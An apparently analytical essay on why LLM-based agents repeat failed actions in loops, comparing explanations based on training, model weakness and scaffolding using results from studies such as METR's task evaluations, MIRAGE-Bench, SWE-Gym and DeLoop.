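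A record of a failure can help an agent even when the failure hasn't been repaired. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused an agent in a simulation of everyday apps just after it had written to a database, then had gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 take over. In some runs, they undid the change in the database. The models then completed 45% of tasks if the history reported that the write had failed, but only 28% if it still reported success. The failure report helped these recent models, so errors in a prompt need not hurt performance. The question for the training view is whether the chat models of 2023 had learned to use such reports.

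### How reasoning before answering changes the effect

Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning of the Qwen3 models that were unaffected and found that it didn't refer back to the earlier answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models re-examine a solution, they mostly confirm their first answer and rarely correct it. Both results suggest that reasoning helps because the model works out the next step afresh, rather than because it finds its old mistakes.

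Tsui's results suggest that correction matters as well. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot of ordinary models by 89.3%. The ordinary models evidently had some ability to correct themselves but seldom used it.

The distinction matters for agents because they can't always start afresh. A model can add the next number correctly without referring to its earlier mistakes, but an agent looking for soap has to rely on its record to know which cabinets it has already opened.

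### The undisclosed training data

The main weakness of this view is that its premise is an inference. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which may have differed from the open datasets that Tsui examined. The pretraining data probably included forum threads in which someone tries a command, gets an error and tries another, so the models may have read many records of failed commands, though not their own. The version of GPT-3.5-turbo that failed to find the soap had also been trained to write function calls. That training evidently did not prevent the loop, but writing a correct call is a different task from deciding what to do after ten calls have failed.

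GPT-4 was also chat-tuned, yet it found the soap and completed most of AgentBench's household tasks. If neither model had practised on its own runs, lack of practice can't explain the difference between them. OpenAI may have trained the two differently, but nobody outside the company can check.

Defenders of the view can reply that experiments on open models test it indirectly. Researchers can fine-tune a chat model on agent runs, put it back in the same scaffold and count the loops. If lack of practice caused the loops, they should become rarer even though the model is no larger. The test is imperfect because fine-tuning may also improve a model's scores by familiarising it with one set of commands, a possibility that *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) raises.

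The kind of fine-tuning also matters. Training on a stronger model's successful runs is still imitation, because the model being trained sees good commands but few of its own mistakes. This should be enough to stop the loops if unfamiliar tools and formats caused them. If the cause was compounding errors, or models mistaking their own guesses for an expert's choices, it should help less than training in which the model acts, fails and learns from the result.

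## The view that the models were too weak

A simpler explanation is that the models of early 2023 reasoned too poorly to escape loops. To leave a loop, an agent has to recognise that its last action failed, work out why, and think of something else to try. If it can't, it may well repeat the action. On this view, models should loop less as their reasoning improves, whether or not developers train them on agent runs.

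GPT-3.5-turbo's search for the soap fits this view well. The model never inferred that it was still at cabinet 1, while GPT-4 moved on in the same scaffold.

### Why a weak model would repeat itself

A weak model could fail in many ways, so the view needs a reason to expect repetition in particular. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* offers one. Suppose a model learns from examples in which the writer, at a certain kind of step, either makes progress or goes back over old ground. Going back looks the same in every problem, so it is easy to learn. The move that makes progress differs from problem to problem, and a weak model can't tell which of n possible moves a given problem needs. If the examples go back with probability p, the model's best prediction is to divide the remaining probability equally:

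```
P(go back)                =  p
P(each of the n moves)    =  (1 - p) / n
```

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, going back has a probability of 0.3 and each of the five other moves has a probability of 0.14. Under greedy decoding, the weak model always goes back, although the examples did so only 30% of the time, and then faces the same choice again. A model that could identify the right move would give it a probability of 0.7 and choose it. Random sampling would eventually let the weak model escape, but it would need about seven tries on average to pick the right move, compared with 1.4 for the better model.

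The researchers reproduced this in small models trained to find routes through simple graphs. Those models were large enough to represent the correct solution, but they didn't learn it in training. "Weak" in this argument therefore means that a model hasn't learned the step it needs, which can happen to a large model too.

The researchers also tested whether a stronger model would loop when continuing a weaker model's text. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, had derived the same fact several times while working on a math problem, then repeated one statement until the end. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and had QwQ-32B, the model whose output it had learned from, continue under greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made substantial progress and didn't loop. This is a single example, but copying alone doesn't easily explain the difference, because both models had the same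 repetitive text in their context.

Comparisons of models of different sizes also support this view. The researchers counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram, a phrase of 30 units, at least 20 times. At low temperature, 76% of responses from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped, compared with 37% from one with 32 billion. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) instead counted failed attempts at contest math problems in which a model kept resuming from a point it had already found to be wrong. Under greedy decoding, the share was 83% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 52% for a 7-billion-parameter one. With random sampling, it was 48% and 38%. DeepSeek had fine-tuned all these Qwen models on the output of the same larger model, R1, so a lack of that training doesn't explain why the smaller ones repeated themselves more. However, this evidence comes from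 written reasoning, where no environment returns an error.

Small gains in ability could also make loops disappear quite suddenly. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the number of steps H that a model can take before its chance of a perfect record falls to one half, if it gets each step right with probability a and never corrects a mistake:

```
H = ln(0.5) / ln(a)
```

A model that gets 95% of its steps right has an even chance of making a mistake within about 14 steps, while at 99.9% accuracy it takes about 693 steps to reach the same chance. If loops usually begin with a mistake, the 95% model would risk a loop in most runs of 20 steps, and the 99.9% model in only 2% of them. Users would see loops nearly disappear even if the model were no better at recovering from mistakes.

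### Harder tasks bring the loops back

The same argument implies that a better model will still loop on problems that are too hard for it. In *Wait, Wait, Wait...*, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. The researchers conjecture that some problems may be hard enough to make any model loop, however large.

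Results from recent models give this view some support. *SpaceAct* (2026) tests three-dimensional spatial reasoning by having agents act in a scene and choose their own camera views. When an agent hits something, the display marks the point of contact. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of consecutive collisions of all the models, but it still followed a collision with another on the next turn 44% of the time. The second collision may have come from a different move, so this figure does not measure how often the agent repeated itself. However, for eight of the nine models with both solved and unsolved runs, camera moves made up a larger share of actions in the unsolved runs. The failing agents kept looking for a better view when they needed to try out an idea.

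Whether looping has faded therefore depends on the tasks. It may almost disappear on a fixed set of household chores as models improve, but models continue to loop on new and harder tests.

### How METR's agents failed

The best-known evidence of a decline comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested models on 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. They then drew random samples of failed runs from two agents. One used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, and the other used o1. The researchers labelled each run by hand with a single reason for its failure:

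| Reason for failure | GPT-4 (31 failed runs) | o1 (32 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental math or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

A run counted as "repeating failed actions" if the agent kept doing something that made no progress, such as running a command that returned an error, without trying another approach. Abandonment included submitting a nonsensical answer or a solution the agent hadn't checked. The categories are judgements about why a whole run failed, so a run that looped for a while and then failed because of a wrong calculation would probably be counted as a reasoning failure.

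The samples are small, but the drop in repetition is too large to attribute to chance. If both agents' failures had the same underlying share of repeats, a split as uneven as 12 and 2 would occur only about 0.2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The size of the drop is much less certain. The 95% confidence intervals are 24% to 56% for GPT-4 and 2% to 20% for o1, so the true share could have fallen by a few points or by more than fifty.

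The rise in abandoned tasks is weaker evidence of a change. Each run has only one label, so when one label's share falls, the combined share of the others has to rise. Among failures other than repeats, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What else differed between the two agents

Kwa and colleagues sampled only failed runs, so their figures don't measure how often the agents looped across all runs. If GPT-4 had failed 70% of its runs and o1 50%, for example, repetition would have caused 27% of all GPT-4's runs to fail and 3% of o1's, a larger ratio than the table shows. Those percentages would still leave out runs in which the agent looped but recovered and succeeded.

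o1 also completed more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for its many abandoned tasks. It is a less likely reason for the drop in repetition, since harder problems produced more looping in the math experiments. A tendency to give up could itself reduce repetition, though, because an agent that submits a poor answer after ten steps has fewer chances to repeat itself than one that keeps trying. That would be a change in when the agent stops, with no improvement in its reasoning.

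The scaffolds differed too. GPT-4 ran in a basic scaffold that carried out the one command the model wrote at each step. The researchers ran o1 in a scaffold called Triframe, where the model writes a plan and then six candidate commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model scores every candidate twice, and Triframe runs the one with the highest average. A failed command runs again only if the model scores it above the other candidates, some of which are there only to add variety. This could reduce repetition with any model.

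The reason for the switch is some evidence against the view that weak reasoning caused the loops. o1 reasoned far better than GPT-4, but Kwa and colleagues changed its scaffold because it seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback in their basic one.

Some of their other observations avoid the scaffold problem. They report that models became better at recovering from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, which ran in the same basic scaffold as GPT-4. In a task that involved debugging a little Python code, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and gave up after many attempts to fix the error. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place and made several failed repairs with a command-line editor, then rewrote the whole file and succeeded. These are impressions from reading selected runs, with no counts of how often models recovered.

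Even a perfect comparison of GPT-4 and o1 would not show why o1 repeated itself less. o1 was the stronger model, and OpenAI had also trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and learns from whether they succeed. The drop in repetition could have come from better reasoning, from practice with its own mistakes, or from both.

### Giving every model the same loop

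*MIRAGE-Bench*, from July 2025, removes the differences in tasks and scaffolds by starting every model from the same history. The researchers ran agents based on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and looked for runs with repeated actions. They froze these runs after the third identical action, and also after the sixth to test more extreme cases. They then gave each frozen history to 13 models, each of which wrote only the next action at a temperature of zero.

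In one history, the agent is looking for an order dated 19 April 2023. It has clicked the same link three times, writing at one step that it needs page 2 of the order history and at the next that it needs page 1. The link doesn't exist. A model fails if it clicks the link again without recognising the repetition. It gets partial credit for clicking something else, and full credit if it also recognises in its reasoning that it was repeating itself. Another model, o4-mini, did the scoring. The table shows how often each model failed:

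| Model | Repeated the action again |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% |

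Fixing the history makes this a fairer comparison than free runs, because every model has to recover from the same failures. In a free run, a strong model makes fewer mistakes, so it seldom fails three times in a row, and when it does, the task is probably unusually hard. Its loop rate therefore depends on both how often it gets stuck and how well it recovers, and the tasks where it gets stuck differ from those where a weaker model does.

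The method has weaknesses. It can't show how often a model would have got into the loop by itself, and strong models' biggest advantage may be that they get into it less often. Most of the models were also shown another model's mistakes as if they were their own. And one different action doesn't prove that the agent has escaped, since it might return to the dead link a step later.

Within those limits, the results give little support to the view that the models were too weak. Qwen2.5-72B is ten times the size of Qwen2.5-7B, but its rate was only four points lower. GPT-4o did no better than Qwen2.5-7B, and when the researchers repeated the test three times at a temperature of 1, the two averaged 23.3% and 23.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the action more often than its predecessor. GPT-4o did beat GPT-4o-mini by nine points, as the view predicts. Small gaps mean little, because o4-mini's scores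 matched those of human scorers in only 76% of 160 cases sampled from across the benchmark.

### Separating ability from training

Developers tend to improve reasoning and add training with tools in the same release, so comparing old and new models can't separate the effects of the two. Separating them requires models with the same training but different ability, or the same ability but different training. The second kind is harder to find because training on agent runs also makes a model better at agent tasks. Researchers would have to match the models on another ability, such as math, and then compare how often they repeat themselves.

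The Qwen2.5 models come close to the first kind, since they belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Comparing the two DeepSeek models tests the view more directly. DeepSeek built its reasoner from the same base model as its chat model and trained it by reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as math and code, instead of on long runs with tools. If better reasoning is enough, the reasoner should loop less than the chat model, and it did (21.3% against 41.7%). This is the best result for the weakness view in *MIRAGE-Bench*, but some histories were too long for the DeepSeek models, so their scores are incomplete. The reasoner also writes a long chain of thought before each action, and the benefit may come from that extra work.

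On a simple task, either a larger model or further training can reduce repetition. Schmied and colleagues tested both in the Gemma 2 family, using their game with ten buttons. The 27-billion-parameter model almost never copied, even without further training. They also trained the 2-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on its own choices in such games. When the history contained up to ten repeats of the last choice, its share of copied choices fell from 70% to 35%, though it stayed high after many repeats.

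The large model's remaining failures are harder to blame on poor reasoning. It tried only about 6.5 of the ten buttons in 50 turns, then kept pressing the best one it had found. In a further test, the researchers had it work through a standard algorithm that gives extra credit to rarely tried buttons. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. GPT-3.5-turbo had similarly failed to act on its own reasoning in the bathroom, where it wrote that it should look elsewhere and then opened the same cabinet again.

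None of these comparisons counts loops in complete agent runs while varying model size and training separately. *SWE-Gym* comes closest, as it reports loop rates for coding agents of several sizes before and after fine-tuning on agent runs.

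## Whether training on agent runs stops the loops

If chat models looped because they had no practice as agents, training on agent runs should reduce the looping, even with the same model size and scaffold. Researchers began such training within months of AutoGPT's release. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 500 runs by GPT-4, and its performance on HotpotQA rose by 77%. *AgentTuning*, from the same month, combined runs from several kinds of task with general chat data to preserve the model's other abilities. The resulting models also did well on agent tasks they had not trained on. *AgentTuning* concluded that the training had brought out an ability the models already had.

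These gains in task performance don't show whether training reduced loops, because a model can do better either by no longer repeating its searches or by writing better ones. To find out, researchers would have to count loops before and after training.

### Imitating successful runs

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* reports how often coding agents looped before and after training. In each task, the agent is given a Python project and a description of a problem, and it succeeds if the tests for that problem pass after it edits the code. The researchers collected 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaging about 19 turns, and fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on them. They tested each model before and after training in the same scaffold, OpenHands, at a temperature of zero. The test tasks came from two sets in SWE-bench, a benchmark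 built from other Python projects: a hand-checked set of 500 (Verified) and a smaller set of 300 (Lite). A run counts as looping if the agent takes the same action three times in a row.

| Tasks | Model size | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 7B | 39.6% | 21.0% | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Verified | 14B | 32.1% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 16.4% |
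| Verified | 32B | 29.4% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Lite | 7B | 47.0% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Lite | 14B | 31.7% | 27.1% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| Lite | 32B | 16.7% | 18.1% | 3.0% | 15.3% |

Training lowered the loop rate in five of the six comparisons and nearly halved it in the best one, but between 18% and 31% of runs still looped afterwards. The 32B model's slight rise on Lite could easily be due to chance, and so could the 14B model's fall there.

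These figures probably understate the improvement, because most of the fine-tuned agents kept working for longer. On Lite, the 32B model's runs grew from 15.5 turns on average to 29.3, which gave it nearly twice as many chances to loop. If the chance p of starting a loop is the same at every turn, the loop rate and the number of turns n determine it:

```
p  =  1 - (1 - loop rate)^(1/n)

32B on Lite, before:  1 - (1 - 0.167)^(1/15.5)  =  1.2%
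32B on Lite, after:   1 - (1 - 0.181)^(1/29.3)  =  0.7%
```

By the same calculation, the rate on Verified fell from 2.3% to 0.7% per turn for the 7B model and from 1.4% to 0.9% for the 32B model. The estimate is rough because getting stuck also changes how long a run lasts. The loop rate for the whole run matters more to someone who needs the task done, and it was still above 20% on Verified at every model size.

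A model trained on ten times as many runs also repeated itself. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 32B model on 5,016 successful runs, nearly all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fine-tuned model solved 40.2% of the Verified tasks, but in more than 25% of its runs it issued the same command at least ten times in a row, compared with less than 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This count ignores a command's arguments, so it includes agents that read ten different files in a row, and most of the longest sequences were of viewing files. Still, runs with a sequence of ten failed 89% of the time. The scaffold may have contributed to the repetition, because it kept only the five most recent tool results in the student's prompt, and an agent that can no longer see a file's contents has a reason to open it again. Even so, the student learned to solve tasks from its teacher's runs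 without learning to repeat itself as rarely as the teacher did.

### How often Qwen3-8B repeats a call

A successful run by a strong model contains few loops, so a model trained to imitate it gets little practice in escaping them. *DeLoop* describes a method, also called DeLoop, that trains a model on its own loops instead. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling functions. The researchers tested the method on 300 tasks, using greedy decoding and at most 30 rounds per task. They counted a run as looping if any call repeated an earlier one with the same arguments and returned the same observation. Because one repeated call is enough, these loop rates will be higher than *SWE-Gym*'s for the same behavior.

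With its full history in the prompt, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs. The researchers then compressed the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens, keeping the instructions, the task and the six latest messages and having the model summarise the rest. The loop rate rose to 57.3%, and to 64.7% when compression began at 2,048 tokens, even though the summary instructions asked the model to preserve the actions it had carried out. With the 4,096-token threshold, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its prompt in 25.2% of runs, and repeated only calls that the summary had replaced in another 32.1%. When an explicit list of past actions was added to the summary, the loop rate was 62.7%.

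Compressing the history also made three of Google's Gemini models loop more often. On the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro's history grew long enough to trigger compression, the model looped in 33.1% of runs with the full history and 61.9% with the compressed one. Llama 3.1 8B's loop rate barely changed, from 44.0% with the full history to 43.7% with compression.

The researchers also tested directly whether the record of a call prevents a repeat. At each of 300 points where Qwen3-8B was about to choose an action after compression, they sampled its choice eight times with the latest completed call in the prompt and eight times without it. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

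A scaffold can also block repeated calls. The researchers built one that returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. The loop rate was 5.7% counting only the calls that ran, but 46.7% counting blocked calls too. The model still issued a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and it used about as many steps and solved about as many tasks.

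### Training a model on its own loops

DeLoop uses preference training, which makes one response more probable than another in the same context. It builds its training pairs from recorded runs. For each looping call, the program looks for the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call. That action becomes the preferred response, and the looping call becomes the rejected one. The prompt for both is the history just before the looping call. If the agent never gets out of the loop, the program makes no pair.

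In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for a server it had not yet visited, starting from row 3, column 0, and got the answer 3,0. Later it ran the same search twice more and got the same answer, because it had never marked that server as visited. Eventually it did:

```
history:    FindUnvisitedOnlineServer(3, 0)  ->  3,0
            ... other actions ...

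rejected:   FindUnvisitedOnlineServer(3, 0)  ->  3,0
preferred:  MarkVisited(3, 0)
```

The rule uses only the actions and observations, so nobody has to supply correct answers or check whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

The training objective is direct preference optimization. It compares the model being trained, which gives an action the probability p, with a frozen copy of the original, which gives it the probability p0:

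```
margin  =  β × [  log p(preferred) - log p0(preferred)
                - log p(rejected)  + log p0(rejected)  ]

loss    =  log(1 + e^(-margin))
```

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which falls as the margin grows. The constant β, here 0.05, controls how far the probabilities have to move. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. In one training log, the average log-probability of the preferred action fell from -44.0 to -51.1, and that of the rejected action fell from -40.6 to -132.6. The margin was then 0.05 × (-7.1 + 92.0), or about 4.25, and the loss was about 0.01.

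The preferred action became less probable too. The objective only requires a gap between the two actions, and almost all of that gap came from making the looping call much less probable.

The researchers compared this with other changes to the same model, all with compression on. One was reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the model produces a group of attempts from the same prompt, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Here the score included a penalty for every looping call.

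| Change to Qwen3-8B | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Duplicate blocker, counting refused calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Imitation of runs that solved the task | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with a loop penalty | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Preference pairs from its own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| None, with the full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |

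Of the three kinds of training, imitation reduced looping the least, apparently because it lacked negative examples. A model trained to imitate only the preferred actions from the 8,000 pairs had a loop rate of 37.7%. Training that also contrasted those actions with the looping calls lowered the rate to 6.1%. The preferred action mattered too, since the rate stayed at 41.9% when a random action from the same history replaced it.

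Reinforcement learning worked best when the reward took loops into account. Rewarding the model for matching a known correct action left the loop rate at 52.7%. In 97.3% of the groups of attempts, every attempt got the same reward, so the model had no difference to learn from. When the researchers gave partial credit and sampled more varied attempts, rewards differed in 20.5% of groups and the loop rate fell to 32.7%, although the reward still ignored loops.

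### Fewer loops, but not always more solved tasks

After training, the 8B model's loops almost disappeared, but its success rate rose by only 0.8 percentage points. The original model had failed in 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others, but the small gain suggests that loops caused little of that difference. More likely, the model got stuck on tasks it would have failed anyway.

The trained agent mainly reached the same result in fewer steps. On 164 of the 300 tasks, it answered within four steps on average. Both agents solved these tasks 30.1% of the time, but the trained agent took an average of 2.7 steps and the original took 13.0.

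Training taught the model to avoid loops, but stopping early also explains much of the drop in its overall loop rate to 6.1%. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained model repeated the call 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%. It was no more likely to choose the action that had ended the loop, but it declared the task done 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, but the loop rate also fell among runs of similar length, from 69.1% to 29.2% for those of 11 to 20 steps.

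Near-duplicate calls also fell, from 34.3% of the model's actions to 19.0%, so the model didn't get around the rule by rewording its calls. But the training also discouraged some sensible retries. At 80 points where an earlier identical call had returned something different, the original model tried the call again in 51.7% of samples, and the trained model in 36.1%.

Larger models benefited more. The researchers trained each model on pairs mined from its own runs, and loops fell from 42.9% to 12.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 38.5% to 12.9% for Qwen3-32B. The 14B model's success rate rose from 45.1% to 52.3%, and the 32B model's from 37.7% to 44.8%. Compression had lowered each model's success rate by about nine points, so the training recovered most of that loss. One possible explanation is that these models could use the rounds they had been wasting to solve more tasks, whereas the 8B model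 could not.

The improvement carried over unevenly to other environments. For this test, the researchers added 4,635 pairs from household tasks and a command-line benchmark to Qwen3-8B's training. Each environment has its own rule for counting loops, so only the changes within a row are comparable:

| Environment | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
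| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 55.2% | 27.6% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| ALFWorld tasks in another scaffold | 79.0% | 73.5% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 73.7% | 40.9% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 96.5% | 83.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

On 830 web research questions, the same model's loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. Training on CodeGym pairs alone brought it down to 6.4%. Transfer failed in the other direction, as a model trained only on pairs from the other environments still looped in 55.3% of its CodeGym runs. Avoiding loops therefore seems to depend partly on a general habit and partly on knowing what a particular set of tools will return.

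### How training can teach an agent to loop

Filtering for successful runs does not keep loops out of the training data, because an agent can repeat itself for a while and still finish. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, found this problem while adapting DAgger, a robotics method in which an expert supplies the right actions for situations that the learner's own actions led to. They let a student model begin a coding task, switched to an expert model at a random turn within the first thirty, and let the expert finish. They kept the runs that passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's part.

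Some of these successful runs were still highly repetitive. Lauffer and colleagues removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. The filter removed 8.5% of the runs for a 7B student and 3.6% for a 32B student. Without it, the 7B model solved 11% of the Lite tasks instead of 17%, and the 32B model solved 36.4% of the Verified tasks instead of 40.0%.

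A few bad runs can do this much damage because every action in a run is a training example. A run with 20 file reads in a row gives the model 20 nearly identical examples of reading another piece of a file. The two students also learned from different experts, the 32B from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 7B from the *SWE-smith* model, which itself tended to repeat the same command many times in a row.

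It is less clear that the unfiltered runs taught the 32B student to loop. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 label the cause of each failed run on the 500 Verified tasks. By their percentages, about 29 of the best model's runs got stuck in a loop, compared with about 22 for the model trained without the filter. The unfiltered runs may have caused other mistakes instead, or GPT-5 may have missed loops, since it read only the last 20 turns of each run and had to choose a single cause.

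Training an agent on its own actions can make it more repetitive. According to *DeLoop*, *RAGEN* (2025) showed that reinforcement learning over many turns can trap agents in repetitive reasoning.

Training can also fail to remove loops that are already there. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 the job of turning Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no chat tuning, into a general assistant. One copy fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions and found that many answers ran until they hit the length limit. On coding problems, where the evaluation used greedy decoding, 331 of the 351 cut-off answers were stuck repeating themselves. On math problems, where it sampled answers at random, 46 of the 486 cut-off answers were repeating.

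The agent then tried GRPO, but after 25 training steps just as many greedy answers reached the limit. The agent attributed this to GRPO training on randomly sampled answers, which rarely loop. A loop that never occurs in training never gets a low score, so nothing makes it less probable. The agent then changed the procedure so that the model used greedy decoding for each practice answer with a probability of one quarter. Some practice answers now looped and scored zero, and whenever another answer to the same problem scored higher, training made the loop less probable. After 20 steps, the number of loops on a small test set had fallen from 86 to 18.

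These loops occurred in written answers, not tool calls, but agents could have the same mismatch between training and use. If developers train an agent with random sampling and users run it at a temperature of zero, as in AutoGPT's settings, its training may contain few of the loops that users will see.

### What each explanation predicted

Training cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, which contradicts the scaffold view that most loops should remain if only the model changes. The trained model looped less with a compressed history than the original did with a complete one. Lost history still matters, because compression alone nearly doubled the loop rate. Greedy decoding is a weaker explanation, since the original model looped in 63.3% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, slightly more than under greedy decoding.

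The copying view predicts that a call in the prompt makes the same call more probable. The removal test found the reverse, and another experiment in *DeLoop* helps explain why. At 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, the researchers varied what the prompt contained about the call:

| What the prompt contained | Share of samples that made the call |
|---|---|
| Nothing, before the agent had first run the call | 73.7% |
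| A note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% |
| The same note, plus the result the call would return | 29.0% |
| The full history, including the call and its result | 16.5% |
| The full history without the record of the call | 53.3% |

Having the call in the prompt made no difference on its own, but the record of having run it made a repeat much less likely. This is strong evidence against copying as the main cause of these loops. It doesn't directly contradict Gumaan's measurements, which used smaller models and calls that had failed, whereas many of the calls here had worked and returned useful information. Copying could also explain some of the 25.2% of runs in which the model repeated a call that was still in its prompt.

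If the training view is right, training should reduce loops without a larger model, and it did in both *SWE-Gym* and *DeLoop*. Learning from the model's own mistakes should also work better than imitation, which *DeLoop*'s comparison with imitation of solved runs supports. However, practice on its own runs was not enough. After training on preference pairs built from random actions in the model's runs, without regard to loops, 69.5% of runs looped, compared with 66.1% before. Expert corrections also did no better than imitation at reducing loops. GPT-5 attributed about 40 of the original 32B student's failures to loops, compared with 28 after ordinary imitation and 29 after training that included corrections. Training seems to help most when it signals that repeating a call is a mistake, which general experience of acting doesn't reliably do.

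None of these studies exactly reproduces the situation of 2023. *DeLoop* calls the original Qwen3-8B "untrained" only because it had not yet trained on the pairs. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models on the output of its larger ones, as Zhou and colleagues note, and *DeLoop* does not report how much agent practice this passed on. Even if it was a lot, the model still had a loop rate of 29% with the full history. *SWE-Gym* is closer to a test of a chat-tuned model, because Qwen2.5-Coder looped often and solved few tasks before training, and imitation removed at most half of its loops.

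The 8B model lost nearly all its loops while solving almost the same number of tasks. This is a clear counterexample to the view that the models looped because they were too weak, which implies that loops should fall only when a model becomes more capable. But the 8B model often left a loop by declaring itself finished, which doesn't require better reasoning. Larger models did loop less before training, which fits this view. In *SWE-Gym*, the 7B model looped in 39.6% of runs on Verified before training, and the 32B model in 29.4%. After training, the rates were 21.0% and 23.8%, so the larger model no longer looped less. On Lite it still did after training, at 18.1% compared with 31.0% for the 7B model.

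## How much models trained to act still loop

Most leading models now get some training on multi-step tool use before release. METR's comparison of GPT-4 and o1 suggests that this training helped, since far fewer of o1's failures came from repeated actions. But measurements from 2026 show that looping has not disappeared. They suggest that strong models seldom repeat one failed command over and over, but still waste steps in ways that a search for identical actions can miss.

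### Two open models with opposite habits

In January 2026, AI safety bodies from eight countries and the European Commission published a joint test of agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity. For the cybersecurity part, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, had two models solve security puzzles to find hidden strings of text. They used 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode, with ten attempts at each. The scaffold gave each model a Linux command line, Python, a command for giving up, and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The temperature was 0.7.

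They counted an attempt as repetitive if the model made the same tool call with identical arguments on three or more turns in a row. They counted its reasoning as stagnant if consecutive steps had a Jaccard similarity above 75%.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Same call three or more times in a row | 28.9% of attempts | 12.4% of attempts |
| Reasoning restated from one step to the next | 55.3% of attempts | 3.6% of attempts |
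| Failed Cybench attempts that used up the token budget | about 81% | 19% |
| Failed attempts that the model abandoned | under 10% | about 40% |

Seah and colleagues identify the models only as E and F, both openly released. Without the names, an outside reader can't check how much training in tool use either model had, and so can't tell from the figures how much looping remains after such training.

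Model E looped more than model F but was, if anything, more capable. In a set of runs at a temperature of 1.0, E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts, compared with 56.5% and 8.2% for F. This doesn't fit well with the view that looping simply reflects weakness. More likely, F looped less because it quit sooner and so had fewer turns in which to repeat itself. Repetition often seemed to make F give up. Continuing for longer helped E little, since doubling the budget to 5 million tokens hardly raised its success rate on Cybench.

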